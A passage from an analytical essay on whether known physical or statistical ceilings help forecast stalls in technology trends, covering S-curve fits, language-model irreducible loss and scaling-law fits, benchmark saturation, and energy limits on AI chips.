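| Assumed ceiling | Year capacity reaches 5.5 TW | Year capacity reaches 24.2 TW |
|---|---|---|
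| 10 TW | 2033 | Never |
| 26 TW | 2030 | 2049 |
| 40 TW | 2029 | 2039 |

Quadrupling the ceiling brings the nearer target forward by just four years, but capacity reaches the further target only with the higher ceiling. A stall forecast is about the later part of the curve, where the ceiling matters most and long-term forecasts have a poor reputation. Meade (1984), in *The use of growth curves in forecasting market development*, already doubted the value of such forecasts.

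Market ceilings also move in ways that physical ones don't. In Wagenvoort's tests on past data, gas and hydropower had stopped gaining share of the world's energy, but their output kept growing because total demand grew by about 2 percent a year, so a fixed ceiling on output was too low. An outside estimate is clearly better than a fitted one for the Carnot bound, but it may not be for a market.

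At first sight, Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2011), in *On the combination of exponential smoothing and diffusion forecasts*, seem to show that supplying a ceiling works. They forecast broadband subscriptions in the United States and in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by projecting recent growth forward and shrinking it by a constant factor φ in each period. Such a forecast levels off at

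final level = latest level + latest growth × φ / (1 − φ)

They chose φ so that the final level equalled the ceiling from a fitted logistic or Gompertz curve. For the OECD, this cut the average error over 30 months from the logistic curve's 10.9 percent to 2.0 percent, but only from the Gompertz curve's 5.2 percent to 5.1 percent. Each comparison used the same ceiling for both methods, so the ceiling can't explain the improvement, which more likely came from starting at the latest observed value. The test was small, with only five half-yearly points held back, which the researchers had interpolated from annual data.

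The closest thing to a real test is Wagenvoort's work on 120 technologies whose growth is complete. A *prior* is the range of values a forecaster considers likely before looking at the data. A narrow prior improved forecasts when it was close to the true ceiling and inflection date, but forecasts were substantially worse for technologies that didn't fit it. Forecasts also improved when the prior reflected only the rough stage a technology had reached, such as 2 to 9 percent of its ceiling. But each forecast started at a known percentage of the final level, so the stage was always correct. An analyst watching a live trend could easily misjudge it.

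In another test, the model received the true ceiling and had to estimate only the growth rate and the timing. It then predicted when each technology would reach four milestones. The median predictions were late by the following number of years:

| Data available to the model | 25% of ceiling | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2.5% of the curve (56 technologies) | 4.7 | 7.9 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
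| First 10% of the curve (86 technologies) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

In simulations, a known ceiling made the estimates nearly unbiased, but real technologies approached their ceilings sooner than the model predicted. The forecasts were also overconfident. Given the first 10 percent of the curve, the 68 percent ranges for the date of the halfway point contained the actual date only 33 percent of the time, or 55 percent after Wagenvoort widened them. No forecaster will know a ceiling better than this, so these errors are close to the smallest the method can achieve so early in a curve.

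When experts disagree about the ceiling, a forecaster could combine forecasts made under each proposed value. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, tested 29 models on simulated data and found it easier to identify a class of suitable models than the best one, so they turned to combining forecasts from different curves. Another option is the method described in *New Models from Old*, which uses the sales histories of dissimilar products to forecast a new one before it has sold anything.

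There appears to be no direct test of this. Such a test would forecast a performance measure, like speed or efficiency, with and without using a physical limit known at the time. The study of ten crops that linked "ceiling pressure" to later stagnation comes closest, because it tracked performance and included regions where yields kept rising. But its ceiling was attainable yield rather than a physical limit.

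### An illustrative Bayesian calculation

Without measured rates, we can only illustrate the value of a matching ceiling with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 trends a 20 percent chance of stalling within ten years, and 200 stall while 800 don't.

Growth has slowed in 90 percent of the trends that will stall and in 45 percent of the others, where the cause is something such as a budget cut or bad luck. That makes 180 slowing trends that will stall and 360 that won't, so knowing only that a trend has slowed raises the chance of a stall from 20 to 33 percent.

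The forecaster then calculates the implied ceiling from the slowdown and compares it with a known limit. Suppose the two match for 40 percent of the slowing trends that will stall. The figure is below half because many stalls have nothing to do with limits. Suppose the two also match by chance for 5 percent of the slowing trends that won't stall.

| | Will stall | Won't stall | Chance of a stall |
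|---|---|---|---|
| All trends | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Growth has slowed | 180 | 360 | 33% |
| Slowed, and the implied ceiling matches a known limit | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Slowed, but the known limit is much further away | 108 | 342 | 24% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the trend will stall / probability if it won't)

The odds of a stall start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. The slowdown is twice as likely in a trend that will stall as in one that won't (0.90 / 0.45), which raises the odds to 0.5. The match is eight times as likely in a trend that will stall (0.40 / 0.05), which raises the odds to 4, a probability of 80 percent. The probabilities for the match apply only to trends that have already slowed, so the calculation doesn't count the slowdown twice.

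A distant limit is much weaker evidence than a matching one. It lowers the chance of a stall only from 33 to 24 percent, which is still above the original 20 percent, because other things could still cause a stall.

The 80 percent chance of a stall depends heavily on how rare accidental matches are. When growth has slowed only slightly, the implied ceiling is so uncertain that many limits would seem to match it. If the rate of accidental matches were 20 percent instead of 5, the chance of a stall would fall to 50 percent. The forecast also depends on whether engineers can get around the limit. If they did so in half of the 72 trends that would otherwise have stalled, only 36 of the 90 matching trends would stall, or 40 percent. That is not far above the 33 percent from the slowdown alone, so a matching limit adds little to the forecast if engineers can often get around it.

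### Why the known cases may mislead

Historical cases can't supply the missing rates, because historians did not choose them at random. People write about steam plants and supersonic airliners because progress stopped, and about lithography because progress continued past the point where experts said it would stop. Overrepresenting stalls makes limits look more reliable than they are, overrepresenting surprises has the opposite effect, and we have no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

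Short interruptions are probably the largest gap in the record. If a trend slowed near an apparent limit, engineers changed a material and growth resumed two years later, few people outside the company would remember it. Such trends belong with the 18 in the calculation that slowed, matched a limit and then resumed. If there were actually 72 trends in that group, a match would mean a 50 percent chance of a stall.

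Adoption researchers had noticed a similar problem by 1972. Chen (1999), in *An Examination of New Product Diffusion in Japan and Taiwan*, quotes a remark from that year that diffusion forecasts owed their success to "the judicious choice of situation, population, innovation, and time frame". Many of the successes were not forecasts. The original test of the Bass model, as Chen describes it, fitted the sales of eleven household products well but used the complete records, so the fit is weak evidence that the model can forecast. Modis (2007) recalls Cesare Marchetti, a veteran of the method, joking that anything that begins and ends will fit a logistic.

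Large datasets can have the same fault. Wagenvoort kept only technologies with a complete S-curve. This makes sense for studying the curve's shape, but it excludes technologies that are still growing and may exclude those that slowed and then took off again. The main results held when Wagenvoort repeated the tests with 34 technologies that had been removed partly by judgement, but those also had complete curves. Effective Executive's *The Myth of S-Curves* reports that most technologies don't follow an S-shaped performance curve, and that several grew again after a period of little or no improvement.

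Selection can also happen within a single case. A steam plant had a Carnot limit, a tighter efficiency limit for the steam cycle and a temperature limit for its steel, and a historian can pick whichever one best explains the stall. If a forecaster compares a slowdown with three independent limits, each with a 5 percent chance of matching by accident, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of a stall given a match drops from 80 to 58 percent.

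### The dataset that would settle it

The remedy is to choose the trends before looking at what happened to them. Researchers could take every performance measure that appears in a fixed set of engineering handbooks and industry roadmaps from, say, 1960, 1980 and 2000. For each one they would record:

- its value and doubling time at that date, and whether growth had slowed
- every limit that experts had published by then, with the inputs they used
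- what kind of limit it was, and whether anyone had proposed a way round it
- research spending and demand, where records exist

The people who collect the limits should not know how each trend turned out, or they will look harder for limits on trends that stopped. Other people would then record growth over the following 10 and 20 years, using a definition of a stall fixed in advance. The data have to include trends that never slowed and trends that slowed and recovered.

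With these records, researchers could compare three sets of forecasts. The first would use only the past growth rate, the second would add any slowdown, and the third would also add headroom. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* reviews a decade of statistical models for performance curves, and these models could supply the first set. If headroom is useful, the third set should give higher probabilities to the stalls that happened without many more false alarms. Separate results for law-based and design-bound limits would show how much of the benefit remains when engineers can change the design.

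The cost records of about 50 technologies that Way and colleagues used to test their forecasts would be an easy place to start, since researchers would only have to add the limits published at each date. But there would probably be too few records. In the illustrative calculation, 90 of 1,000 trends both slowed and matched a known limit, so finding even 20 such trends would take more than 200 records. Researchers would need even more if many of the trends depended on the same component, as clock speed and transistor density do, because a single change in transistor design can affect both.

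## Irreducible loss as a floor for language models

A language model learns by predicting text, and text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model would make some errors, so a model's average error has a floor above zero. By some estimates, the best models' error is less than 10 percent above that floor. This may be only a weak sign of a stall, because the estimates are much less certain than the Carnot bound, and a model's error in predicting text may not limit what it can do.

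### What the loss measures

Developers split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the preceding tokens (the *context*), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on the token that follows is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the *nat* (about 1.44 bits), and a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The average loss over a large body of text is the *cross-entropy loss*, which training reduces.

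Suppose that after a certain context people write "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent of the time. A model that gives each word 50 percent has an average loss of 0.69 nats. A model that gives them exactly 70 and 30 percent has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. The 0.61 is the *entropy* of the next word given its context, a measure of how unpredictable the word is. The first model's extra 0.08 comes from its wrong probabilities.

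The same split holds for any text:

loss = entropy of the text given its context + the model's divergence from the true probabilities

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. The entropy is therefore the *irreducible loss*, and the divergence is the *reducible loss*.

This floor is a mathematical result, as firm as the Carnot bound, and it too has conditions, since it applies only to a given body of text and amount of context. Its value is hard to find because nobody knows the true probabilities of what people will write next. A model's average loss on unseen text can't be lower than the entropy, so it gives an upper limit for the entropy but no lower limit.

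A model's own uncertainty doesn't reveal the floor either, even if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that the tokens to which it gives a 70 percent chance turn up 70 percent of the time, and so on for every other probability. A calibrated model's average uncertainty equals its loss, but that loss can include more than the text's own unpredictability. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is far above the floor.

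### The scaling law

The best-known estimate of the floor comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. The term with A is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with B is the loss due to limited data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it should correspond to the entropy of natural text. Their values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

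They then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token

About 0.25 of this is reducible.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated the fit and got a higher floor. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. For the same model, the two fits compare as follows:

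| Nats per token | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The totals differ by only 2 percent, but the reducible loss is more than a third smaller in the second fit. Reading losses from colours adds some error, but the main cause was in the original analysis. One of its lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula fit even worse. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their own E, which is less than 2 percent of E but about a fifth of the reducible loss.

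The error did little harm to the law's main use, deciding how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. In 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* tested how far changes to the method and data altered the original advice, and confirmed it. The error matters more for forecasts of the loss itself. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, which takes about 100 times the computing power, the original formula gives a loss of 1.81. That loss is impossible under the second fit, whose floor is slightly higher.

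In the formula, the loss approaches E without ever reaching it. The reducible part can keep halving, and each halving takes roughly the same multiple of computing power, about 100 under the original fit and 50 under the replication. The floor therefore sets no date by which improvement must stop, although the gains in total loss become very small. The headroom calculation is misleading here because dividing Chinchilla's loss by the original floor gives 1.15, or a fifth of a halving, which suggests that progress is almost over.

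### Newer estimates of the floor

Models have improved a great deal since Chinchilla, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much reducible loss the best ones had left in 2026. They measured loss per byte, which for English text is nearly the same as per character. Converted to bits, their figures for two kinds of text are:

| Bits per byte | Educational web pages, 512 bytes of context | Web pages collected in August 2026, up to 1,024 tokens |
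|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss of any model tested | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) |
| Estimated floor | 0.593 | 0.458 |
| Range considered for the floor | 0.593 to 0.638 | 0.375 to 0.481 |

On the central estimates, reducible loss makes up 7 percent of the best model's total loss on the educational pages and 5 percent on the recent ones.

The range for the educational pages is only a rough guide, because the true floor could be below it. Its lower end is the central estimate itself, extrapolated from the losses of released models, and its upper end is the best loss so far.

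For the recent pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did more to find the range of possible floors. They assumed that 28 groups of models from five families were all approaching the same floor. They tried many values for it, refitted the other terms each time, and kept every value whose squared error was within about 26 percent of the best. This gave a range of 0.375 to 0.508, but they lowered the upper end to 0.481 because a floor can't be higher than a loss a model has already achieved. They call the result a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval, and describe uncertainty about the floor as their most important limitation.

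The reducible share of the best model's loss runs from zero at the top of that range to 22 percent at the bottom. A forecaster therefore can't tell from these data whether prediction of ordinary web text is close to its limit or can still improve considerably.

Another of their experiments gives a minimum for the reducible loss without extrapolation. If several models trained separately on the same data make different mistakes, combining their predictions cancels some of those mistakes. Three versions of a model with 9.7 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.644 bits per byte on the recent pages, but 0.628 when combined. At least 0.016 bits per byte of the average model's loss was therefore reducible. The reducible loss is probably much larger, because combining models can't remove mistakes that all of them share.

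### The entropy of English

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the predictability of English in 1951, long before language models existed. He had people guess a text one letter at a time. From the number of guesses they needed, he calculated that someone who has seen the previous 100 letters still lacks between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information about the next one.

Shannon thought the entropy per letter levelled off at about 100 letters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same data fitted a continuing decline, in proportion to one over the square root of context length. If that decline continued forever, the entropy would approach zero, and a reader with enough context could predict almost every letter.

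In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) extended Shannon's guessing game to contexts of about 10,000 characters, using four language models to predict the text. On general web text, the loss was still falling slowly at the longest contexts. The losses of three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the decline comes from the text, not from any one model. The loss also kept falling on English Wikipedia but seemed to level off on poetry.

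As the context grew, a rising share of tokens became almost certain. A long article may repeat a name or phrase, and a model with the earlier use in its context can predict the later one. The decline was much slower than the one Hilberg proposed, so the result doesn't show that the entropy reaches zero. Scheibner and colleagues also leave open whether the differences between kinds of text come from the texts themselves or from the models' training data.

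Context also helps to explain why loss falls as training data grows. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly related. If the strength of the relation falls as n^(−β) for tokens n apart, and random noise in a training set of P tokens falls as P^(−1/2), a model can detect relations only up to a distance of about

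n = P^(1/(2β))

More data therefore lets the model use more distant context. If the entropy given n tokens of context approaches its final value as n^(−γ), the reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). (This β describes the text and is not the β in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.) The predicted exponent closely matched those of small models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles.

For Wikipedia, Cagnetta and colleagues put γ at about 0.27. At that value, making the context ten times as long removes nearly half of the gap between the current entropy and the value it approaches as context grows. A model limited to 512 bytes of context has a higher floor than one whose context holds a whole book, so developers can lower the floor by lengthening the context.

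### Why a fitted floor is not independent evidence

E depends on the body of text and the length of context. If the unit is nats per token, it also depends on the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a text has an entropy of 0.55 bits per character. E is then 1.5 nats per token with four characters per token and 1.9 with five, although the text is equally predictable in both cases. That difference is larger than the disagreement over Chinchilla, so floors in nats per token are comparable only between models with the same tokenizer.

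A forecaster could control for all of this and still have a poor estimate, because E is an asymptote fitted to the trend, not independent of it. Even Cagnetta and colleagues, who derived their exponent from the statistics of text, had to train language models to measure how entropy falls with context.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much scaling-law fits to the same data can disagree. They fitted the scaling law to four published sets of training runs with the standard method, then searched for other coefficients that matched the data at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the computing power of the largest run, the fits' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Part of the spread arose because the standard method often missed the best fit. But in artificial data, two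 fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

Two other tests support this. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* found that the law described Hoffmann and colleagues' data well when fitted to all of it, but that its predictions for larger models got worse the further it had to extrapolate. *Predict before you train* applied the law to a particle-physics task whose irreducible loss is certainly above zero. The fitted value was near zero, and the researchers declined to treat it as the real floor.

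The estimate can also come out too high. For one comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an earlier estimate of the floor, 0.630 bits per byte, for C4, a collection of web pages from 2019. Another model in their tests, GLM-4.5-Base, had a loss of 0.602 on the same pages. Either the estimate was too high or the model had memorized some of the text during training, which is quite possible with pages that old.

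The kind of model affects the estimate too. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* found a higher fitted irreducible loss for models that fill in missing words across a passage than for models that write from left to right. The predictability of text does not depend on the model used, so unless the texts differed, some of the fitted E must have come from the models or from how the researchers scored them.

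### Whether a floor in loss limits ability

Among models of the same kind, lower loss generally goes with better performance. But the loss is an average over every token, and a few tokens can determine whether an answer is right. Suppose that a 1,000-token solution to a problem depends on one step, and that training raises the model's probability of choosing the correct token there from 1 to 90 percent. The model now usually solves a problem it almost always failed before. The loss on that token falls by 4.5 nats, but the average over the solution falls by only 0.0045 nats, or about 0.2 percent of Chinchilla's loss.

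Even the smaller estimate of Chinchilla's reducible loss, 0.16 nats per token, adds up to about 160 nats over 1,000 tokens, enough for some 35 improvements of about 4.6 nats each. A small remaining loss per token can therefore leave room for large improvements in ability, although much of it could equally come from details that nobody cares about.

Rare tokens also matter when a model generates text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) analyses a simplified model whose output goes wrong whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. Ordinary text has so many rare words that this risk hardly falls as the training data grows. For one set of stories, the theory implies that cutting the resulting error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. In tests on models with up to about 70 billion parameters, improvement was similarly slow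 for text but faster for computer code.

Models write long, coherent answers despite this apparent limit. Cao and colleagues found that *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes a model less likely to wander. The tuning also raises the model's loss on human text. The model becomes more useful while moving away from the floor, so the floor can't be what limits its usefulness.

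Reinforcement learning further separates a model's ability from its prediction loss. A model trained on records of human chess games can't predict the players' moves perfectly, because people choose different moves in the same position. If developers then reward the model for winning, it may get worse at predicting human moves as it learns to play better ones. The entropy of human play therefore limits how well a model can imitate people, but not how well it can play chess. The same applies to mathematical proofs and computer programs if the training process can check whether they are correct.

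Tools change what a model needs to predict. A model that has only its training data can't be certain of yesterday's temperature in Oslo, but a model with a search tool can look it up. Once the search result is in the context, the entropy of the answer falls almost to zero, so the earlier floor is correct only for a model without the tool.

There is also no scale for measuring how much ability a given fall in loss brings. Temperature has an *interval scale*, on which each additional degree is the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property, and compares loss to human reaction time. Reaction time has exact units and is weakly related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent. If loss falls by 0.1 one year and half as much the next, progress in ability may have slowed, stayed the same or sped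 up.

Lewis makes the same objection to claims of exponential progress, including those based on METR's time horizons. A flattening loss curve is therefore only weak evidence of a stall, as a steep curve on some other measure is only weak evidence against one. A second essay, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, recommends tracking particular milestones instead of reducing ability to one number.

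### Tasks that have error floors

Some tasks do have a limit that no model can pass. Nobody can predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average, however capable they are. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, generalizes this point into an argument that every task has a *reliability ceiling*:

reliability ceiling = 1 − (uncertainty about the output given the input / uncertainty about the output without it)

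Suppose the output of a task carries 10 bits of uncertainty and reading the request removes 8 of them, so the ceiling is 0.8. Suppose also that 1.5 of the remaining 2 bits concern facts that somebody could supply, such as a customer's address, and the other 0.5 concern matters of taste with no right answer. Supplying the facts would raise the ceiling to 0.95, but more information could not raise it further.

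Majumdar accepts that formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified programs have a ceiling of 1. Medical diagnosis and factual questions can approach 1 with enough information. Only tasks such as creative writing and open-ended advice remain permanently below 1.

As evidence, Majumdar compares the best scores on published tests with how close the leading models' scores are to each other. On mathematics tests where the leaders scored similarly, the best scores were nearly perfect, while on most writing tests the leaders scored similarly but well below the maximum. The pattern fits the theory, but similar scores among today's leading models don't prove that they have reached a limit. The models may share a weakness that later ones will overcome, and human or automated graders may rarely give writing full marks.

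The ceiling is also less restrictive than it sounds, because it concerns how much information a model's output can contain about one particular reference answer. Two excellent essays on the same subject may share hardly a sentence. A model could write better essays than any person and still be unable to predict which essay a given person wrote. Majumdar allows for this with programs by counting any version that passes the tests as correct, but essays have no equally clear rule.

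Majumdar's second argument is that longer outputs are more likely to fail. If every token has at least a small chance ε of ruining the output, the chance that an output of L tokens succeeds is at most e^(−εL). With ε at one in a thousand, that limit is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and less than 1 percent for 5,000. The calculation assumes that later tokens can't repair an earlier mistake, which is reasonable for text that a model must write once from start to finish, but not for a program that it can run and correct repeatedly. Majumdar finds that checking and correcting the work along the way slows the decline, and that doing so is much easier for code than for poetry.

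Error floors therefore exist, but mostly for tasks where information is missing or people disagree about what is right. A forecaster who expects a stall in work with checkable results needs a reason other than an error floor.

### When a test reaches 100 percent

Test scores have an obvious ceiling, but progress in 2026 showed that this ceiling can reveal little about ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

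A score of 100 percent on a puzzle test can't rise any further. A forecaster who plotted the scores would see very rapid growth, then a complete stall at a ceiling known in advance. But the test sets that ceiling, so a model that could solve puzzles ten times as hard would also score 100 percent.

A model's score also depends on the test set-up. Astra scored 100 percent on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3 percent on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

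Test scores usually rise more slowly as they near the maximum, because fewer wrong answers are left to correct. A model that cuts its error rate from 50 to 5 percent gains 45 points, but another tenfold cut gains only 4.5. Lewis notes that slower gains near the top of a test don't prove that AI is approaching a limit, and that a perfect score doesn't imply complete mastery.

Scores on some tests stop rising well below 100 percent. If a question has several reasonable answers but the answer key accepts only one, even an ideal model will lose marks. Majumdar found that the best models had similar scores, well short of perfect, on two question-answering tests with ambiguous questions. A forecaster should check the disputed questions before treating the plateau as a limit on the models.

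Chess programs reached this stage years ago. The best ones almost always draw when they play each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organizers can no longer tell from ordinary games which is stronger. They now start many games from positions that favor one side. Lewis explains that the stronger program is better at winning from the favored side and at holding a draw from the other.

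## Energy limits on AI computing

The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is easy to calculate, unlike the lowest possible error of a language model. AI chips use vastly more than this minimum energy. The limits that might matter soon depend on how engineers build chips, and experts' estimates of the remaining room for improvement range from a factor of two to a factor of a thousand.

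### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information produces heat. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit can be in either of two states, but once erased it is in state 0, whatever it held before. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Erasing the bit therefore lowers the cell's entropy from k ln 2 to zero. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, which at temperature T takes an amount of heat equal to

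minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A colder chip has a lower limit but needs a refrigerator, and by the Carnot bound, the chip and refrigerator together still release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat per bit into a room at 300 kelvin.

Physicists confirmed the Landauer limit experimentally in 2012, but ordinary circuits operate far above it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching one gate in a modern processor takes 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 30,000 times the limit.

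### From erasing bits to doing arithmetic

AI developers count computation in *floating-point operations*, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. One operation takes many logic gates, and most gates lose information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

Ho and colleagues estimated that multiplying two four-bit numbers takes a circuit of at least 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch each time. If each switch used only the Landauer minimum energy, a chip could perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ of these multiplications per joule. Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, performs about 1.9 × 10¹³ per joule, about 600,000 times fewer.

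No conventional chip could close that gap, because its signals must withstand thermal noise. The chance that random motion carries a system over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit would be useless. A barrier of 40 kT reduces it to about 4 in 10¹⁸, which better suits a chip with billions of transistors switching billions of times a second.

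Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They added up two costs:

energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × capacitance per metre × wire length × voltage²

The second cost arises because a chip must charge a wire to send a signal along it. Ho and colleagues assumed that each switch charges one wire, and gave every quantity a range:

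| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, and wires charged, per four-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire length per switch (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

At the middle of every range (the geometric mean), switching and wires each use a little over 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges many times and got a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because a high value for either energy dominates the sum.

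Ho and colleagues left out leakage through switched-off transistors. A chip with the 80 billion transistors of Nvidia's H100 would leak about 520 watts with older flat transistors, but only about 0.01 watts with modern fin-shaped ones. Leakage grows, however, if designers lower the voltage too far. Other research that Ho and colleagues cite suggests practical chips need at least 0.5 volts. At that voltage, the wires would use four times as much energy as at the middle of the voltage range.

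This ceiling rests on thermodynamics, but it applies only to certain chip designs. Ho and colleagues based their estimate of 30 switches on existing multiplier circuits and calculated wire lengths by assuming that today's proportions will persist as transistors shrink. They also excluded analog chips, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory.

### How many doublings are left

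Ho and colleagues calculated the headroom at 16 bits, the precision at which developers then trained most models. They assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, because the number of steps in a simple multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits. This gives a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 200 times what the H100 achieved, or 7.6 doublings. They give a range of 50 to 1,000 times, or 5.6 to 10 doublings. That range covers roughly one standard deviation either way, so the true ceiling has perhaps a one-in-three chance of lying outside it.

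To convert this to years, a forecaster needs the doubling time of chip efficiency, for which the research group Epoch AI has published two conflicting figures. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a growth rate that doubles efficiency every 2.1 years. *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40 percent figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be 29 percent a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years.

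The starting point needs updating too. Nvidia rates Rubin at 3.5 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second and 4 × 10¹⁵ at 16 bits. (Its advertised figure of 5 × 10¹⁶ relies on skipping zeros.) Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* put the chip's power at roughly 1.8 kilowatts before its release. In Microsoft's *Maia 200*, the company says its own AI chip performs more than 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second within 750 watts. Set against Ho and colleagues' central ceiling at the same precision, the chips compare as follows:

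| Chip and precision | Headroom | Doublings | Years at 2.1 per doubling | Years at 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022), 16 bits | 207 | 7.7 | 16 | 21 |
| Rubin (2026), 16 bits | 130 | 7.0 | 15 | 19 |
| Rubin (2026), 4 bits | 240 | 7.9 | 16 | 21 |
| Maia 200 (2026), 4 bits | 350 | 8.5 | 17 | 23 |

At four bits, Rubin would reach the ceiling between about 2042 and 2047. Using the full range for the ceiling widens this to between 2038 and 2054.

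The two precisions give different headroom because real chips don't follow the square rule. Rubin performs about 9 times as many operations at four bits as at 16 bits, while the square rule would give 16 times as many.

Efficiency at 16 bits rose only about 1.6-fold between the H100 and Rubin, or 12 percent a year. If growth fell from 40 to 12 percent a year because of an approaching ceiling, that ceiling would be only 1.5 times Rubin's efficiency under the logistic formula. The estimated ceiling is 130 times Rubin's efficiency, so something else must explain the slowdown. The most likely cause is that Nvidia concentrated on lower precisions, since efficiency at eight bits rose about 3.4-fold over the same period. That source of growth is running out. Epoch AI notes that the common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to eight or four and have little or no room to shrink further.

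The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025) cites a small experimental four-bit chip from 2022 that reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule, about five times Rubin's figure and a fiftieth of the central ceiling. Test chips can reach such figures under favorable conditions, without the memory and connections that a data-center chip needs, so the result is evidence that circuits can be this efficient, but not that companies will soon sell such chips.

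### Why industry roadmaps leave less room

*Industry perspective* (Frank and Edwards, 2025) gives a much more pessimistic estimate. It reports that the semiconductor industry's public roadmaps project only a twofold improvement in gate-level efficiency over the next dozen years, whereas the recent trend would have produced four to six doublings. An earlier talk, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023), put the thermal noise limit about eightfold away.

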